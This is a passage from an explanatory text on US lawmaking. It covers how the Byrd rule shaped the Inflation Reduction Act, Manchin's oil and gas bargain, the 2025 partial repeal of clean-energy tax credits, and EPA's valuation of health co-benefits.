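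Several of the lost measures came back. Congress renewed the opioid law in a standalone bill in December 2025. The pharmacy rules and a longer extension of remote appointments became law in another spending package in February 2026. At the end of 2025 Congress had still not passed a full renewal of the pandemic law, although it continued to fund many of the programs year by year. Pharmacists and employers lobbied for the pharmacy rules, and patients would have noticed losing their remote appointments, but few voters would notice a lapse in pandemic planning until there was a pandemic.

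### Did it help that few people noticed?

The AIM Act passed with its opponents' knowledge. Barrasso had fought it publicly for months, and senators had blocked a major energy bill over it. Between March and December 2020, Barrasso won concessions and agreed to the act, but the energy bill stalled again after the deal. The sponsors needed both Barrasso's consent and a bill that Congress had to pass.

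The other measures followed a similar pattern but dealt with opponents in different ways. Tobacco companies had come to support the higher minimum age for buying tobacco. In 2015, Republicans and Democrats traded concessions. Opponents of the synthetic nicotine provision knew about it but were too weak to stop it, though it is still the best candidate for a measure that passed because it drew little attention.

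Privacy probably helped during the negotiations. Lee (2019), in *Congressional Transparency*, told a House committee that when one piece of an unfinished deal leaks, opponents of that piece mobilize before anyone can show them what they would get in return. She cited a 1996 pesticide law that Henry Waxman negotiated in secret with a Republican. Waxman's method was to announce the whole agreement together with endorsements from the main interest groups. Such secrecy ends once there is a deal, and it works only if the negotiators have satisfied the people who could wreck the deal.

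In 2024 the sponsors had satisfied the committees and most of the health lobbies, but Musk and Trump objected to the package as a whole. A measure's sponsors can do little about such an objection. Timing also mattered. When Trump attacked the 2020 package, both chambers had already passed it, so nobody could drop individual provisions. In 2024 the attack came before the first vote, so House leaders could save the spending by cutting nearly everything else from the bill.

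Critics object that members cannot read such bills before voting. The Heritage Foundation's *9 Things You Need to Know* complained in 2020 that the House enforces its 72-hour waiting rule selectively. *What is Congress hiding*, an essay on the 2015 omnibus, said the package contained bills that even the relevant committee chairs had not known about. If so, the clearance that Reynolds and Hanson's aides described does not always happen.

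The objection is weaker for measures that committees had examined in public, such as the higher minimum age for buying tobacco and the PREVENT Pandemics Act, than for the synthetic nicotine provision, which had no committee vote of its own. But putting even a well-studied measure in a year-end bill can prevent legislators from amending it. In December 2020, for example, a senator who thought the HFC limits were too strict or too weak could not offer an amendment to change them.

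## How budget rules shaped the Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in 2009 to rule out for climate legislation. The Senate was split 50–50 and every Republican opposed the Act, so it needed Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote and would have had no chance if it had required 60 votes. But the Byrd rule limits reconciliation to provisions that are essentially budgetary, so the Act's climate provisions offer hundreds of billions of dollars in subsidies and impose very few requirements on polluters.

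### From budget resolution to final vote

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, a plan for federal spending and revenue. Both chambers adopt the resolution, but it does not go to the president or become law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* explains that reconciliation can follow only if the resolution includes instructions to particular committees. The instructions specify how much each committee is to change spending or revenue under the laws it oversees. The Senate adopted the resolution behind the Inflation Reduction Act on August 11, 2021, and the House followed on August 24.

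The committees then draft their parts of the bill. The House passed its version, the Build Back Better Act, that November, and Senate Democrats negotiated a smaller one until the next summer.

Before the Senate debates a reconciliation bill, the parliamentarian reviews it in what staff call the "Byrd bath". Aides from both parties submit written arguments about disputed provisions and then argue in person. The parliamentarian usually replies with a paragraph or less, and the sponsors rewrite or remove any provisions that fail. In May 2026 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that several parts of that year's immigration bill broke the Byrd rule. Republicans expected to rewrite or drop them before a committee took up its part of the bill the following week, according to Roll Call's *wrapup busy week ends in byrd bath* (2026).

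The House does not have a Byrd rule, but it can't ignore the Senate's, because a House bill with too much nonbudgetary material can lose its protection from filibusters altogether. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June 2025, after passing its tax and spending bill, the House voted to delete the passages that the parliamentarian considered a threat to that protection.

A provision that breaks the rule can still become law unless a senator raises a point of order against it on the Senate floor. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the parliamentarian's advice, and a successful objection removes only the offending text, which may be as little as one word. In 2022 Democrats wanted to cap the price of insulin at $35 a month for people with private insurance. Fifty-seven senators voted to waive the rule, three short of the 60 needed, so that cap came out of the bill,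 while a similar cap for Medicare patients stayed in.

When the time for debate runs out, senators can keep offering amendments, and the Senate votes on one after another with almost no discussion. Nothing limits the number, so this "vote-a-rama" often lasts all night. The amendments have to obey the Byrd rule too. Senators offer many of them only to make the other party cast an awkward vote. The 2022 vote-a-rama ended when the Senate passed the bill on August 7. The House accepted the Senate's text five days later, and President Biden signed it on August 16.

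### The six tests

A provision breaks the Byrd rule if any one of six descriptions fits it. Most of these examples come from the Congressional Research Service.

| The provision | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes neither spending nor revenue | Titles, findings and statements of policy |
| Costs money although its committee has missed its budget target | Medicaid spending in a 1996 welfare bill, because the committee's savings for 2002 were about $881 million too small |
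| Lies outside the committee's subject | A 2015 amendment on guns and civil liberties, offered to a health bill |
| Has budgetary effects that are "merely incidental" to its other effects | The 2021 attempt to raise the minimum wage |
| Adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, without savings to offset the cost | A 2003 amendment that would have ended some revenue increases in 2015, two years after that period |
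| Changes Social Security's retirement or disability programs | Language in a 2015 bill on the use of Social Security numbers |

Congress made the 2017 tax law's cuts for individuals temporary because of the test for later deficits. The cut for corporations could be permanent because other changes to business taxes covered its cost.

The first test has an exception for words that do not themselves spend or raise money but are "terms and conditions" of a provision that does. Parliamentarians have taken this to mean that the words must be necessary for deciding how the government pays out or collects the money. Suppose a bill gives cities $1 billion to buy electric garbage trucks. The definition of an electric truck can stay, because it determines which purchases qualify. A sentence requiring private companies to retire their diesel trucks by 2030 would have to be removed, because it does not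 affect how the grants are paid out.

Lawmakers can attach a condition to a subsidy that serves a different goal from the subsidy itself. The Inflation Reduction Act gives some clean-energy projects the full value of their tax credits only if they pay workers the prevailing local wage. Republicans challenged this condition, but the Senate parliamentarian let it stand. In 2025 senators similarly tied broadband money to a pause in state AI laws.

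### What counts as "merely incidental"

Most Byrd rule disputes are about whether a provision's effects on the budget are "merely incidental" to its other effects. In *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Gould studied how parliamentarians apply these words, using interviews with Senate aides and a large collection of rulings that the Senate Budget Committee published in 2022. The parliamentarian asks whether a provision's policy change substantially outweighs its budgetary one. This test is much harder for provisions to pass than one based on ordinary English, in which an effect that makes up 40 percent of a provision's importance isn't merely incidental.

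Provisions can fail the Byrd rule even when they involve large sums. In 2021 Democrats tried to give permanent residence to about 8 million immigrants. Budget officials estimated that this would add $140 billion to deficits, because the immigrants would qualify for federal benefits. The parliamentarian rejected the proposal, saying that its effect on people's lives far outweighed its effect on the budget. In 2015 Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy insurance. Repealing it along with a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion, but she rejected that too. Less than a month later she let them reduce the penalty for being uninsured to zero, which had almost the same effect, because earlier reconciliation bills had often changed the size of penalties.

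Nobody can measure a change in immigration status and a change in the deficit on the same scale. Gould finds that parliamentarians have therefore developed several rules of thumb. They look more favorably on a provision if:

- it moves federal money directly, instead of through its effects on the wider economy;
- people or companies can choose whether to take part;
- it adjusts an existing program or tax;
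- it affects more than a handful of recipients;
- it resembles something that they have allowed before.

Several aides also thought that controversy counts against a provision in close cases, although the rule does not mention it.

Senate parliamentarians can follow a precedent even when they doubt it was right. They used to hold that opening the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil drilling broke the Byrd rule. A new parliamentarian reversed that position in the mid-1990s without a public explanation. When Republicans put Arctic drilling in the 2017 tax law, the parliamentarian's office allowed it but wrote that it would probably have refused if the question had been new.

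Representative Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, compared applying the Byrd rule to holding a seance with the late Senator Byrd. Gould rejects the view that parliamentarians make up their answers, but argues that people no longer agree on the rule's purpose. The senators who wrote it wanted to keep reconciliation for reducing deficits, but since 1996 the Senate has also used reconciliation to increase them. Another purpose might be to protect companies and individuals from coercion by a bare majority, but this doesn't explain why a bare majority can raise taxes, which are compulsory, or why it can't repeal a regulation. Without an agreed purpose, it is difficult to say which rulings are mistakes, and people drafting a new kind of provision can only guess how the parliamentarian will rule.

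### The clean-electricity payment program

The most direct way to clean up the power supply would have been a clean-electricity standard, which resembles the renewable-power requirement in Waxman–Markey but counts every source that emits little or no carbon dioxide. It was a poor fit for reconciliation because it would have imposed a requirement on companies.

House Democrats designed a substitute based on payments and penalties, the $150 billion Clean Electricity Performance Program. A supplier that raised its share of clean electricity by at least 4 percentage points in a year would receive $150 for each megawatt-hour of the increase beyond the first 1.5 points. A supplier that missed the target would pay the government $40 for each megawatt-hour of the shortfall.

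A utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year and raised its clean share from 40 to 44 percent would receive $37.5 million for 2.5 points of the increase, or 250,000 megawatt-hours. If it raised the share by only 1 point, it would be 300,000 megawatt-hours short and would owe $12 million.

The program had a reasonable chance of surviving the Byrd rule because it would have spent a great deal of federal money directly. Opponents could have argued that it was a new program meant to transform an industry and that the payments for missing the target amounted to a mandate. The question became irrelevant in October 2021, when Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate energy committee, told the White House that he would not support the program. Manchin said that utilities were already moving to cleaner power and that taxpayers should not pay them to do it. His opposition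 was enough to block the program in a 50–50 Senate. The House left it out of the bill it passed in November, months before the Byrd rule dispute over the bill's climate provisions reached its decisive stage in the Senate.

Democrats wrote the program as a set of payments because of the Byrd rule, but it never became law because Manchin opposed it. If the Senate had had 51 reliable votes for the program and the parliamentarian had agreed, it might have enacted something close to a national clean-electricity standard through reconciliation.

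### Why subsidies and the methane charge fit

Tax credits and grants met nearly all of the parliamentarian's informal criteria. They move federal money directly, they are voluntary, and the tax code already contained credits for wind and solar power. The rule also did not require Congress to cap the number of companies that could claim the new credits. The bank Credit Suisse thought the Act's climate spending might exceed $800 billion, more than twice the official estimate.

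The Act contains one significant charge on pollution. Oil and gas companies already had to report greenhouse gas emissions from any facility that emitted the equivalent of more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The Act makes them pay for each ton of methane above a threshold, which for wells is a small percentage of the gas sold. Congress took the thresholds from voluntary goals that many of the companies had adopted. A company that reports 1,400 tons against a threshold of 1,000 owes the charge on 400 tons, or $360,000 at the 2024 rate of $900 a ton. The rate was to rise to $1,500 by 2026.

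A legal limit on methane would have broken the Byrd rule, as Gould notes, but a charge raises revenue directly. Budget officials expected the charge to raise $6.35 billion by 2031. It was meant to make companies reduce their leaks, and the government would collect less if they did. Gould suggests that a charge high enough to make nearly everyone change their behavior might raise so little that the parliamentarian would reject it, though this does not seem to have happened.

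The drafters also used the charge to encourage ordinary regulation. A facility stops owing it once it complies with EPA's methane regulations, but only if those regulations are in force in every state with such facilities and cut emissions at least as much as a rule EPA proposed in November 2021. If the regulations were delayed or weakened, companies would keep paying. The exemption was budgetary because it determined who owed money. To soften the charge, the Act included $1.55 billion to help companies measure and reduce their emissions. It also ordered EPA to base reported emissions on measurements, because studies had found that companies greatly underreported them. Congress postponed the charge in 2025.

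### Seven new sections of the Clean Air Act

*The Clean Air Act Amendments of 2022* (Dotson and Maghamfar, 2023) is the fullest account of how the drafters worked within the rule. Greg Dotson had been chief counsel to the Senate environment committee, and Dustin Maghamfar had advised the House energy committee. Both were involved in the negotiations and know them at first hand, but they also have an interest in reading the law broadly. They report that the Inflation Reduction Act gave EPA $41.457 billion, more than four times its annual budget. Most of the money went through seven new sections of the Clean Air Act.

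| Section | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | Zero-emission trucks and buses | $1 billion |
| 133 | Cleaner equipment at ports | $3 billion |
| 134 | Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which finances clean-energy projects through nonprofit lenders | $27 billion |
| 135 | Programs to reduce emissions from electricity | $87 million |
| 136 | Methane reductions, alongside the charge | $1.55 billion |
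| 137 | State and local climate plans | $5 billion |
| 138 | Projects in disadvantaged communities | $3 billion |

Congress put these programs inside the Clean Air Act rather than in separate provisions, so the Act's existing rules on inspections, penalties, record-keeping and citizens' lawsuits applied to them automatically. Dotson and Maghamfar doubt that Congress could have enacted such rules through reconciliation. The drafters also deleted a clause giving EPA power to write regulations on methane, because the Act already gave it that power.

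Republicans removed only one provision related to the Clean Air Act. It would have given EPA $45 million to apply existing sections of the Act to greenhouse gases. The House bill listed nine sections and the Senate version eight. The Senate first voted to keep the provision, but the parliamentarian then advised that it was too broad, and Lindsey Graham raised the point of order that struck it. The money was a tiny part of the bill, but to lawyers the provision was potentially among the most valuable, because it would have shown Congress paying EPA to regulate greenhouse gases under specific, existing powers.

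Graham also had the bill's title removed because a title doesn't affect spending or revenue, so the words "Inflation Reduction Act" do not appear in the law.

### Did the definitions confirm EPA's authority?

The House bill mentioned greenhouse gases many times without defining them. During the Senate's review, negotiators worried that the term might cover water vapor, which also traps heat, or imply that greenhouse gases were separate from air pollutants. Senate drafters first borrowed a definition from the Clean Air Act's section on renewable fuels. Some negotiators objected that this definition might let EPA skip the finding of harm it normally must make before regulating a gas.

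The drafters finally agreed to define greenhouse gases in each new section as "the air pollutants carbon dioxide, hydrofluorocarbons, methane, nitrous oxide, perfluorocarbons, and sulfur hexafluoride." The definition was acceptable as a term of the grants because it determined what EPA could spend the money on. They had to repeat it because the Byrd rule kept them from amending the Clean Air Act's general definitions, a change that would not have affected the budget.

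Dotson and Maghamfar argue that the words "air pollutants" matter far beyond the grants. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas had written that the Supreme Court was wrong in 2007 to count greenhouse gases as air pollutants, but Congress has now put the Court's conclusion into the statute. The two lawyers also cite three other provisions as support. The methane exemption rests on the assumption that EPA can regulate methane from wells. Another provision gives EPA $18 million to ensure that emissions fall "through use of the existing authorities" of the Clean Air Act. A third pays states to adopt California's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which would make no sense if those standards were illegal.

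This argument is awkward because the sponsors' procedure required the definitions to be details of spending programs, while in court they would have to show what Congress thought about regulation. Dotson and Maghamfar reply that the definitions restate existing law without expanding it, and that a reconciliation law binds courts as much as any other. That is a fair answer to the claim that Congress meant to replace regulation with subsidies, but they also concede that the Act gave EPA no new power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. Some of their best evidence of congressional intent is a statement by Frank Pallone, the chair of the House energy committee, but the Congressional Record printed it a week after Biden signed the law, and judges usually give such late statements little weight.

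In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for its limits on those emissions from vehicles. It interpreted the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles as covering only air pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The Inflation Reduction Act's definitions call greenhouse gases "air pollutants", but this does little to rule out EPA's interpretation. The vehicle section requires EPA to regulate pollutants that contribute to dangerous "air pollution", and the definitions do not specify whether global warming counts as such pollution. Each definition also applies only to the section that contains it. The definitions probably made it harder to argue that carbon dioxide is not a pollutant, but EPA's interpretation did not depend on that argument.

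### The rule protects climate law in 2025

Parliamentarians apply the Byrd rule to repeal as well as enactment, so if a simple majority cannot enact a policy through reconciliation, it generally cannot repeal it that way either. MacDonough gave this as one reason for rejecting the 2021 immigration plan, because a later majority could have used the same precedent to take legal status away from immigrants.

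Republicans encountered this principle in June 2025, when they used reconciliation for their own tax and spending bill. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian rejects EV rule repeal, permitting provision* (2025) reports that MacDonough let them take back unspent money from the Inflation Reduction Act but not repeal the authorizations for EPA's programs. Repealing an authorization that had no money left presumably would not have changed federal spending. Because the authorizations remain, a future Congress can fund these programs again without recreating them.

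Sources count the affected provisions differently. *Parliamentarian rules against IRA, permitting provisions in megabill* (Picon, 2025) reported that eight sections of the bill failed in one round of rulings, three of them from the environment committee. The Washington Examiner's *Parliamentarian axes auto emissions rule rollback and permitting reform from GOP megabill* counted 22 separate provisions aimed at the Inflation Reduction Act. Republicans could still abolish the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, the largest of the seven new programs. The sections for the other six remained in the Clean Air Act, along with their definitions of greenhouse gases.

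MacDonough also blocked the repeal of EPA's limits on pollution from cars. The Byrd rule, which would have kept Democrats from writing those limits into the 2022 law, now kept Republicans from using the same procedure to remove them. EPA could still repeal the limits by regulation.

Another rejected provision would have let developers pay a fee for a faster environmental review that could not be challenged in court. The fee would have raised money, as the methane charge did, but that was not enough to justify changing people's right to sue. A few days later, MacDonough ruled against several more provisions, including some to encourage fossil fuel production (Inside EPA, *Senate Rules Chief Blocks Fast Track For GOP Fossil Fuel Measures*, 2025).

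E&E News' *The latest megabill details on energy and environment* reports that most of the environmental text survived, including a provision to eliminate fines on carmakers whose vehicles use too much fuel. The fuel-economy standards, which are separate from EPA's pollution limits, would remain law, just as the requirement to buy health insurance did after Congress eliminated its penalty in 2017. A simple majority could not repeal either requirement through reconciliation, but it could remove the penalties for violating them.

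## The Inflation Reduction Act's economic framing and its partial repeal

On December 19, 2021, a month after the House passed the Build Back Better Act, Joe Manchin announced that he would vote against it. He said he could not "go home and explain it to the people of West Virginia", according to Connecticut Public's *Joe Manchin says he won't support President Biden's Build Back Better plan* (2021). Seven months later he agreed to a smaller bill, named the Inflation Reduction Act, that kept much of the clean-energy money and reduced the deficit.

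### From Build Back Better to the Inflation Reduction Act

DW's *'Build Back Better': Manchin refuses to vote for Biden bill* (2021) reported that Manchin's main stated reason was rising prices. The White House replied in *Statement from Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (Psaki, 2021) that the budget estimate he cited assumed Congress would extend the bill's programs without paying for them, which Biden had not proposed.

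On July 14, 2022, after another bad inflation report, Manchin told Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, that he would not support the energy and tax provisions, according to E&E News' *Manchin* (2022). He told a radio host that he wanted to see July's inflation figures first. Democrats expected to pass a bill on health care alone, and Good Morning America reported that some senators had begun to accept this. But on July 27, before July's figures were available, Manchin and Schumer announced a deal.

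The bill's leading supporters described it differently to different audiences. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (2022), Manchin began with inflation and the national debt, declared Build Back Better dead, and presented the energy provisions as protection against dependence on hostile countries. In *Joint Statement From Leader Schumer And Senator Manchin Announcing Agreement*, Schumer and Manchin (2022) listed about $300 billion in deficit reduction ahead of $369.75 billion for energy and climate programs, and predicted that the bill would cut carbon emissions by roughly 40 percent by 2030. In *Dear Colleague on the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi (2022) told Democrats who had already voted for a larger climate bill that the new bill contained many of Biden's proposals and would "combat the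 climate crisis".

The economic framing was partly accurate. The bill raised more money than it spent, by official estimates, and it let Medicare negotiate some drug prices. Its name was less accurate, since the Congressional Budget Office expected it to raise or lower inflation in 2023 by no more than 0.1 percentage point. Biden said a year later that he regretted the name.

Manchin shaped this framing more than anyone else, and he was also its most important audience. No Republican voted for the bill, and most other Democrats would have accepted more climate spending with less talk of inflation. The framing gave Manchin a way to explain his vote to West Virginians, but its effect can't be separated from that of the concessions he won at the same time.

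### The oil and gas terms

The deal required the government to lease more land and seabed for oil and gas. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats’ major climate bill has resurrected federal oil and gas leasing* describes these terms as necessary for Manchin's support. The main ones were:

- The Interior Department had to reinstate a lease sale in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal court had canceled it in January 2022 because the department had not properly considered greenhouse gas emissions, according to Holland & Knight (2022). The department then accepted 307 bids worth about $190 million.
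- It had to hold three more offshore sales that it had called off that May, one in Alaska by the end of 2022 and two in the Gulf by March and September 2023.
- For ten years, it may not lease seabed for wind farms unless it has offered at least 60 million acres of seabed for oil and gas in the previous year.
- It may not approve wind or solar projects on federal land unless it has held an onshore oil and gas sale in the previous 120 days. It must also have offered 2 million acres over the past year, or half of what companies asked for, whichever is less.

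If companies asked for 3 million acres, for example, the department would have to offer 1.5 million before it could approve a solar project. The Biden administration planned qualifying offshore sales only in 2025, 2027 and 2029. The Congressional Research Service's *Offshore Wind Provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act* (2024) notes that this schedule would have prevented new wind leases during some periods.

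In return, environmental groups got stricter terms for oil and gas leasing on federal land. According to the Interior Department, the Act raised the royalties, rents and minimum bids that companies pay, and ended leasing without competitive bids.

Manchin also wanted faster permits for pipelines and power lines. The Byrd rule kept most such changes out of the bill, so Biden, Schumer and Pelosi promised to pass a separate permitting law by the end of September. Once the Act became law, Manchin could no longer use his vote on it as leverage. He pulled the permitting proposal from a stopgap spending bill that September because it lacked 60 votes, and in December the Senate rejected it as an amendment to the defense bill, 47–47. The debt-limit law of June 2023 included some permitting changes and approved a gas pipeline that starts in West Virginia. In 2004, supporters of tobacco regulation had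 accepted a similar promise of a separate vote and got even less from it.

### Does combining policies make climate law more popular?

Many advocates thought that voters, too, would prefer climate policy combined with economic benefits. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this idea in a conjoint experiment with a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. Participants chose one policy package from each pair they were shown. The researchers varied the packages' contents at random to measure how much each component raised or lowered the chance that people chose a package.

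Good Authority's *Protesters want justice* reports that adding an economic policy, such as retraining for fossil fuel workers or a job guarantee, raised support by an average of 12 percentage points over climate policy alone. Adding social policies such as affordable housing raised it by 11 points. Economic policies did not reduce Republican support, but free college and government-run health insurance did.

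When asked directly, 68 percent of respondents preferred to combine climate policy with social and economic issues, while 18 percent preferred to address climate change alone, according to Bergquist (2019), *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change*. When a May 2020 survey asked about pandemic relief instead, 58 percent wanted Congress to focus on relief alone, according to Equitable Growth's *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages*. But in an experiment within the same survey, adding wind and solar investment to a relief package raised support by 8.5 points. People may object to combining policies in principle and still like a particular combination.

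Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, found no such benefit. In 2021 they asked 2,521 adults, half liberal and half conservative, to rate four climate policies on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). One group saw the climate policies alone, while the other groups saw each policy paired with one addition.

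| Addition | Change in average support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | No clear change |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | No clear change |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | Conservatives liked the package less |
| Pause on new EPA regulations | −0.08 | Liberals liked the package less |

The largest drop was about a quarter of the distance between "slightly support" and "slightly oppose". Including a pause on regulations, which was meant to appeal to conservatives, did not make them more favorable to the package.

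The different methods may explain much of the disagreement. A person who dislikes every climate bill still has to choose one in a conjoint experiment, and may pick the one with job training, but can rate both bills at zero in a survey like Marshall's. The conjoint result is therefore better evidence of what people prefer in a climate package than of whether they would support one. A larger study, *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, surveyed 9,115 people in the United States and Germany. It found that packages can raise support by making policy seem more effective, but that people may also focus on the most costly parts.

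Neither American experiment tested lower drug prices or deficit reduction, which were central to the 2022 bill. The tested policy closest to Manchin's oil and gas terms was the pause on EPA regulations, which made the package less popular. A concession can therefore reduce public support and still be worth making if it wins the one vote a bill needs.

The Act's framing seems to have reached few voters. In a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll a year after it passed, about seven in ten Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it, and people who don't know about a law are unlikely to credit it for a new factory. Support for tax breaks for renewable power also fell, from 85 percent in 2020 to 72 percent in 2024, according to Resources for the Future's *American Climate Policy Opinions*. The Act did not prevent that drop, though the polling does not show that the Act caused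 it.

### The theory that factories would protect the law

Supporters had another reason to expect the Act to last. Its subsidies would pay for factories and power plants, and the workers, owners and local governments that benefited would press their representatives to keep the money coming. Members of Congress who had voted against the Act might defend it once their districts depended on it.

Spending on building and deploying low-carbon technology was 71 percent higher in the two years after the Act than in the two years before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). By most counts, at least three-quarters of the announced investment went to Republican-held districts.

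Some Republicans then behaved as the theory predicted. Eighteen House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2024 to oppose a full repeal of the credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. Four Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Jerry Moran and Thom Tillis, wrote their own letter that April.

But Republicans needed money to pay for tax cuts, and future tax credits were an obvious source, as the health-prevention fund had been. The final bill passed the House 218–214 in July 2025 with only two Republicans opposed, so at least 19 of the 21 who had signed the March letter voted for it. Tillis voted no, mainly because of cuts to Medicaid. The other three senators voted yes. The bill passed the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so any one of them could have defeated it.

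Republican defenders of the credits used their influence to change the bill instead. The House version would have largely eliminated the two main credits for clean electricity, and a Senate draft added a new tax on wind and solar power. According to *Setbacks and Silver Linings*, from C2ES, a group that promotes climate policy, several Republicans secured a late change that let projects keep the credits if they started construction within a year.

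### What the 2025 law ended and kept

The table combines both parts of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), with details on wind components from C2ES. The budget estimates run through fiscal year 2033 or 2034.

| Technology | What happened to the tax credit | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars and trucks | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 2025 | Saves $189.7 billion |
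| Vehicle chargers | Ended after June 2026 | Saves $2 billion |
| Home solar panels and geothermal heat pumps | Ended after 2025 | Saves $77.4 billion |
| Home efficiency improvements | Ended after 2025 | Saves $21.2 billion |
| Efficient new homes | Ended after June 2026 | Saves $5.4 billion |
| Wind and solar farms | Shortened: projects must start construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power before 2028 | Saves $152.2 billion, together with the next row |
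| New nuclear, geothermal and storage projects | Kept in full for projects that start construction before 2033 | See above |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept | None |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40 percent for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $10.9 billion |
| Clean-energy parts | Shortened for wind parts, which lose the credit after 2027, and for critical minerals | Saves $48.8 billion |
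| Hydrogen | Shortened: projects must start construction before 2028 instead of 2033 | Saves $5.9 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029, but reduced for aviation fuel | Costs $25.7 billion |

Most of the surviving electricity and manufacturing credits also gained restrictions on companies with ties to China and a few other countries. Wind and solar farms whose construction began before 2025 kept the older credits.

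The savings estimates are rough. Officials estimated that restricting the clean-electricity investment credit would save $136.7 billion, but in 2023 they had estimated that abolishing it would save only $90.5 billion. They changed their methods and assumptions between the two estimates.

The charge on methane leaks is still law, but companies will not have to pay it until 2034. Congress also took back the unspent part of the $1.55 billion meant to help them reduce leaks, and repealed the Act's royalties on methane that companies burn or release on federal land, according to IEA's *Inflation Reduction Act 2022* (2025).

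The 2025 law expanded the oil and gas side of Manchin's bargain. It requires quarterly lease sales in several states, opens another 4 million acres to coal leasing and lowers royalties, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Republicans therefore expanded what Democrats had conceded in 2022 while cutting much of what Democrats had received in return.

### Emissions and the industry a year later

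The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Princeton researchers estimated the 2025 law would add about 190 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year and reduce investment in electricity and clean fuels by $500 billion by 2035. C2ES gives a higher figure of 470 million tons, or 7 percent of national emissions. That seems to be the annual increase in 2035, after many years without the plants that the credits would have helped to build.

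Early evidence shows that the partial repeal has hurt clean energy but not caused it to collapse. Electric vehicles made up 5.9 percent of new car sales in the second quarter of 2026, about two percentage points less than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026). BloombergNEF, a research firm, expected 42 percent less new wind power through 2035 than it had before the budget law. Companies had canceled projects worth billions of dollars, including battery and electric-vehicle plants.

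Electricity demand was rising quickly, partly because of data centers, and the fastest way to meet it was often wind, solar and batteries. BloombergNEF's wind forecast in May 2026 was 13 percent higher than its first forecast after the law passed. Developers had also rushed to start construction before the July deadline, so the figures from early 2026 may make the industry look healthier than it will be without the credits. The decline also had causes other than the 2025 law. The administration was slowing permits for renewable projects, and demand for electric cars had disappointed some carmakers before Congress ended the subsidies.

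### Did local investment protect the credits?

On one reading, the economic framing won Manchin's vote but gave the Act no lasting protection. The best evidence is the credit for new electric cars, which nearly 488,000 people claimed in 2023, for an average of $6,709, according to the Congressional Research Service. The benefit was large and visible, and battery and car factories had opened in many Republican districts, but Congress ended the credit within three months of passing the repeal. The free screenings in the Affordable Care Act had stronger support, perhaps because patients expect to use them again, while a driver who has already bought an electric car loses nothing when the credit ends.

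The other reading is that protection worked for some technologies, such as hydrogen. Several drafts would have ended the hydrogen credit quickly, but senators from states with planned projects helped keep it available until 2028. The credit for manufacturing solar and battery parts also survived, although restrictions and the early end for wind parts cut its expected cost by about half.

Local investment doesn't explain other cases well. Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma produce more wind power than any other states, but wind still lost its credits early. Geothermal plants supplied only 0.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, yet their credits survived. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, Noah Kaufman offers another explanation, that subsidies for new technologies are cheap and encourage innovation, while wind and solar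 are mature enough to compete without help. This fits geothermal but not existing nuclear plants, which use old technology and whose credit would have cost about $25 billion through 2033.

Most of the surviving credits had Republican support that did not depend on the Act's new factories. Oil companies can use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil, and farmers sell crops that are made into fuel. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended geothermal energy as a way to power AI and manufacturing and keep electricity prices down. Wind and electric cars could create jobs, but Trump and many other Republicans opposed them as part of Biden's climate policy.

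New investment seems to have protected individual projects better than whole programs. The extra year for wind and solar and the later deadline for hydrogen both helped developers who had already spent money on planning. Republicans could meet these companies' most urgent demands and still vote to end the subsidies for later projects.

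## Justifying climate rules by cleaner air

EPA has often defended a limit on one pollutant largely by citing the deaths it expects the limit to prevent by also reducing another. A power plant that emits less carbon dioxide or mercury usually also emits less of the pollution that forms fine particles, which are under 2.5 micrometers wide and get deep into people's lungs when inhaled. Economists call this health gain a co-benefit, a benefit other than the one the rule was written to produce.

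In the earlier cases, sponsors combined measures in one bill. Here an agency combines two aims in its argument for a single rule, and no legislator has to vote on the combination. Without the health benefits, many rules would have seemed to cost more than they were worth. But an agency can also reverse its own decisions. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone. It repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles the next month and most of those for power plants in September.

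### How EPA valued an avoided death

Since Ronald Reagan, presidents of both parties have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. For an air pollution rule, EPA normally estimated the health benefits in four steps:

1. Analysts estimate how much less pollution factories, power plants or vehicles will emit.
2. They use a model of the atmosphere to work out where the air will become cleaner, and by how much.
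3. They take from health studies the link between particle levels and death rates, and calculate how many deaths the cleaner air will prevent.
4. They multiply that number by the "value of a statistical life".

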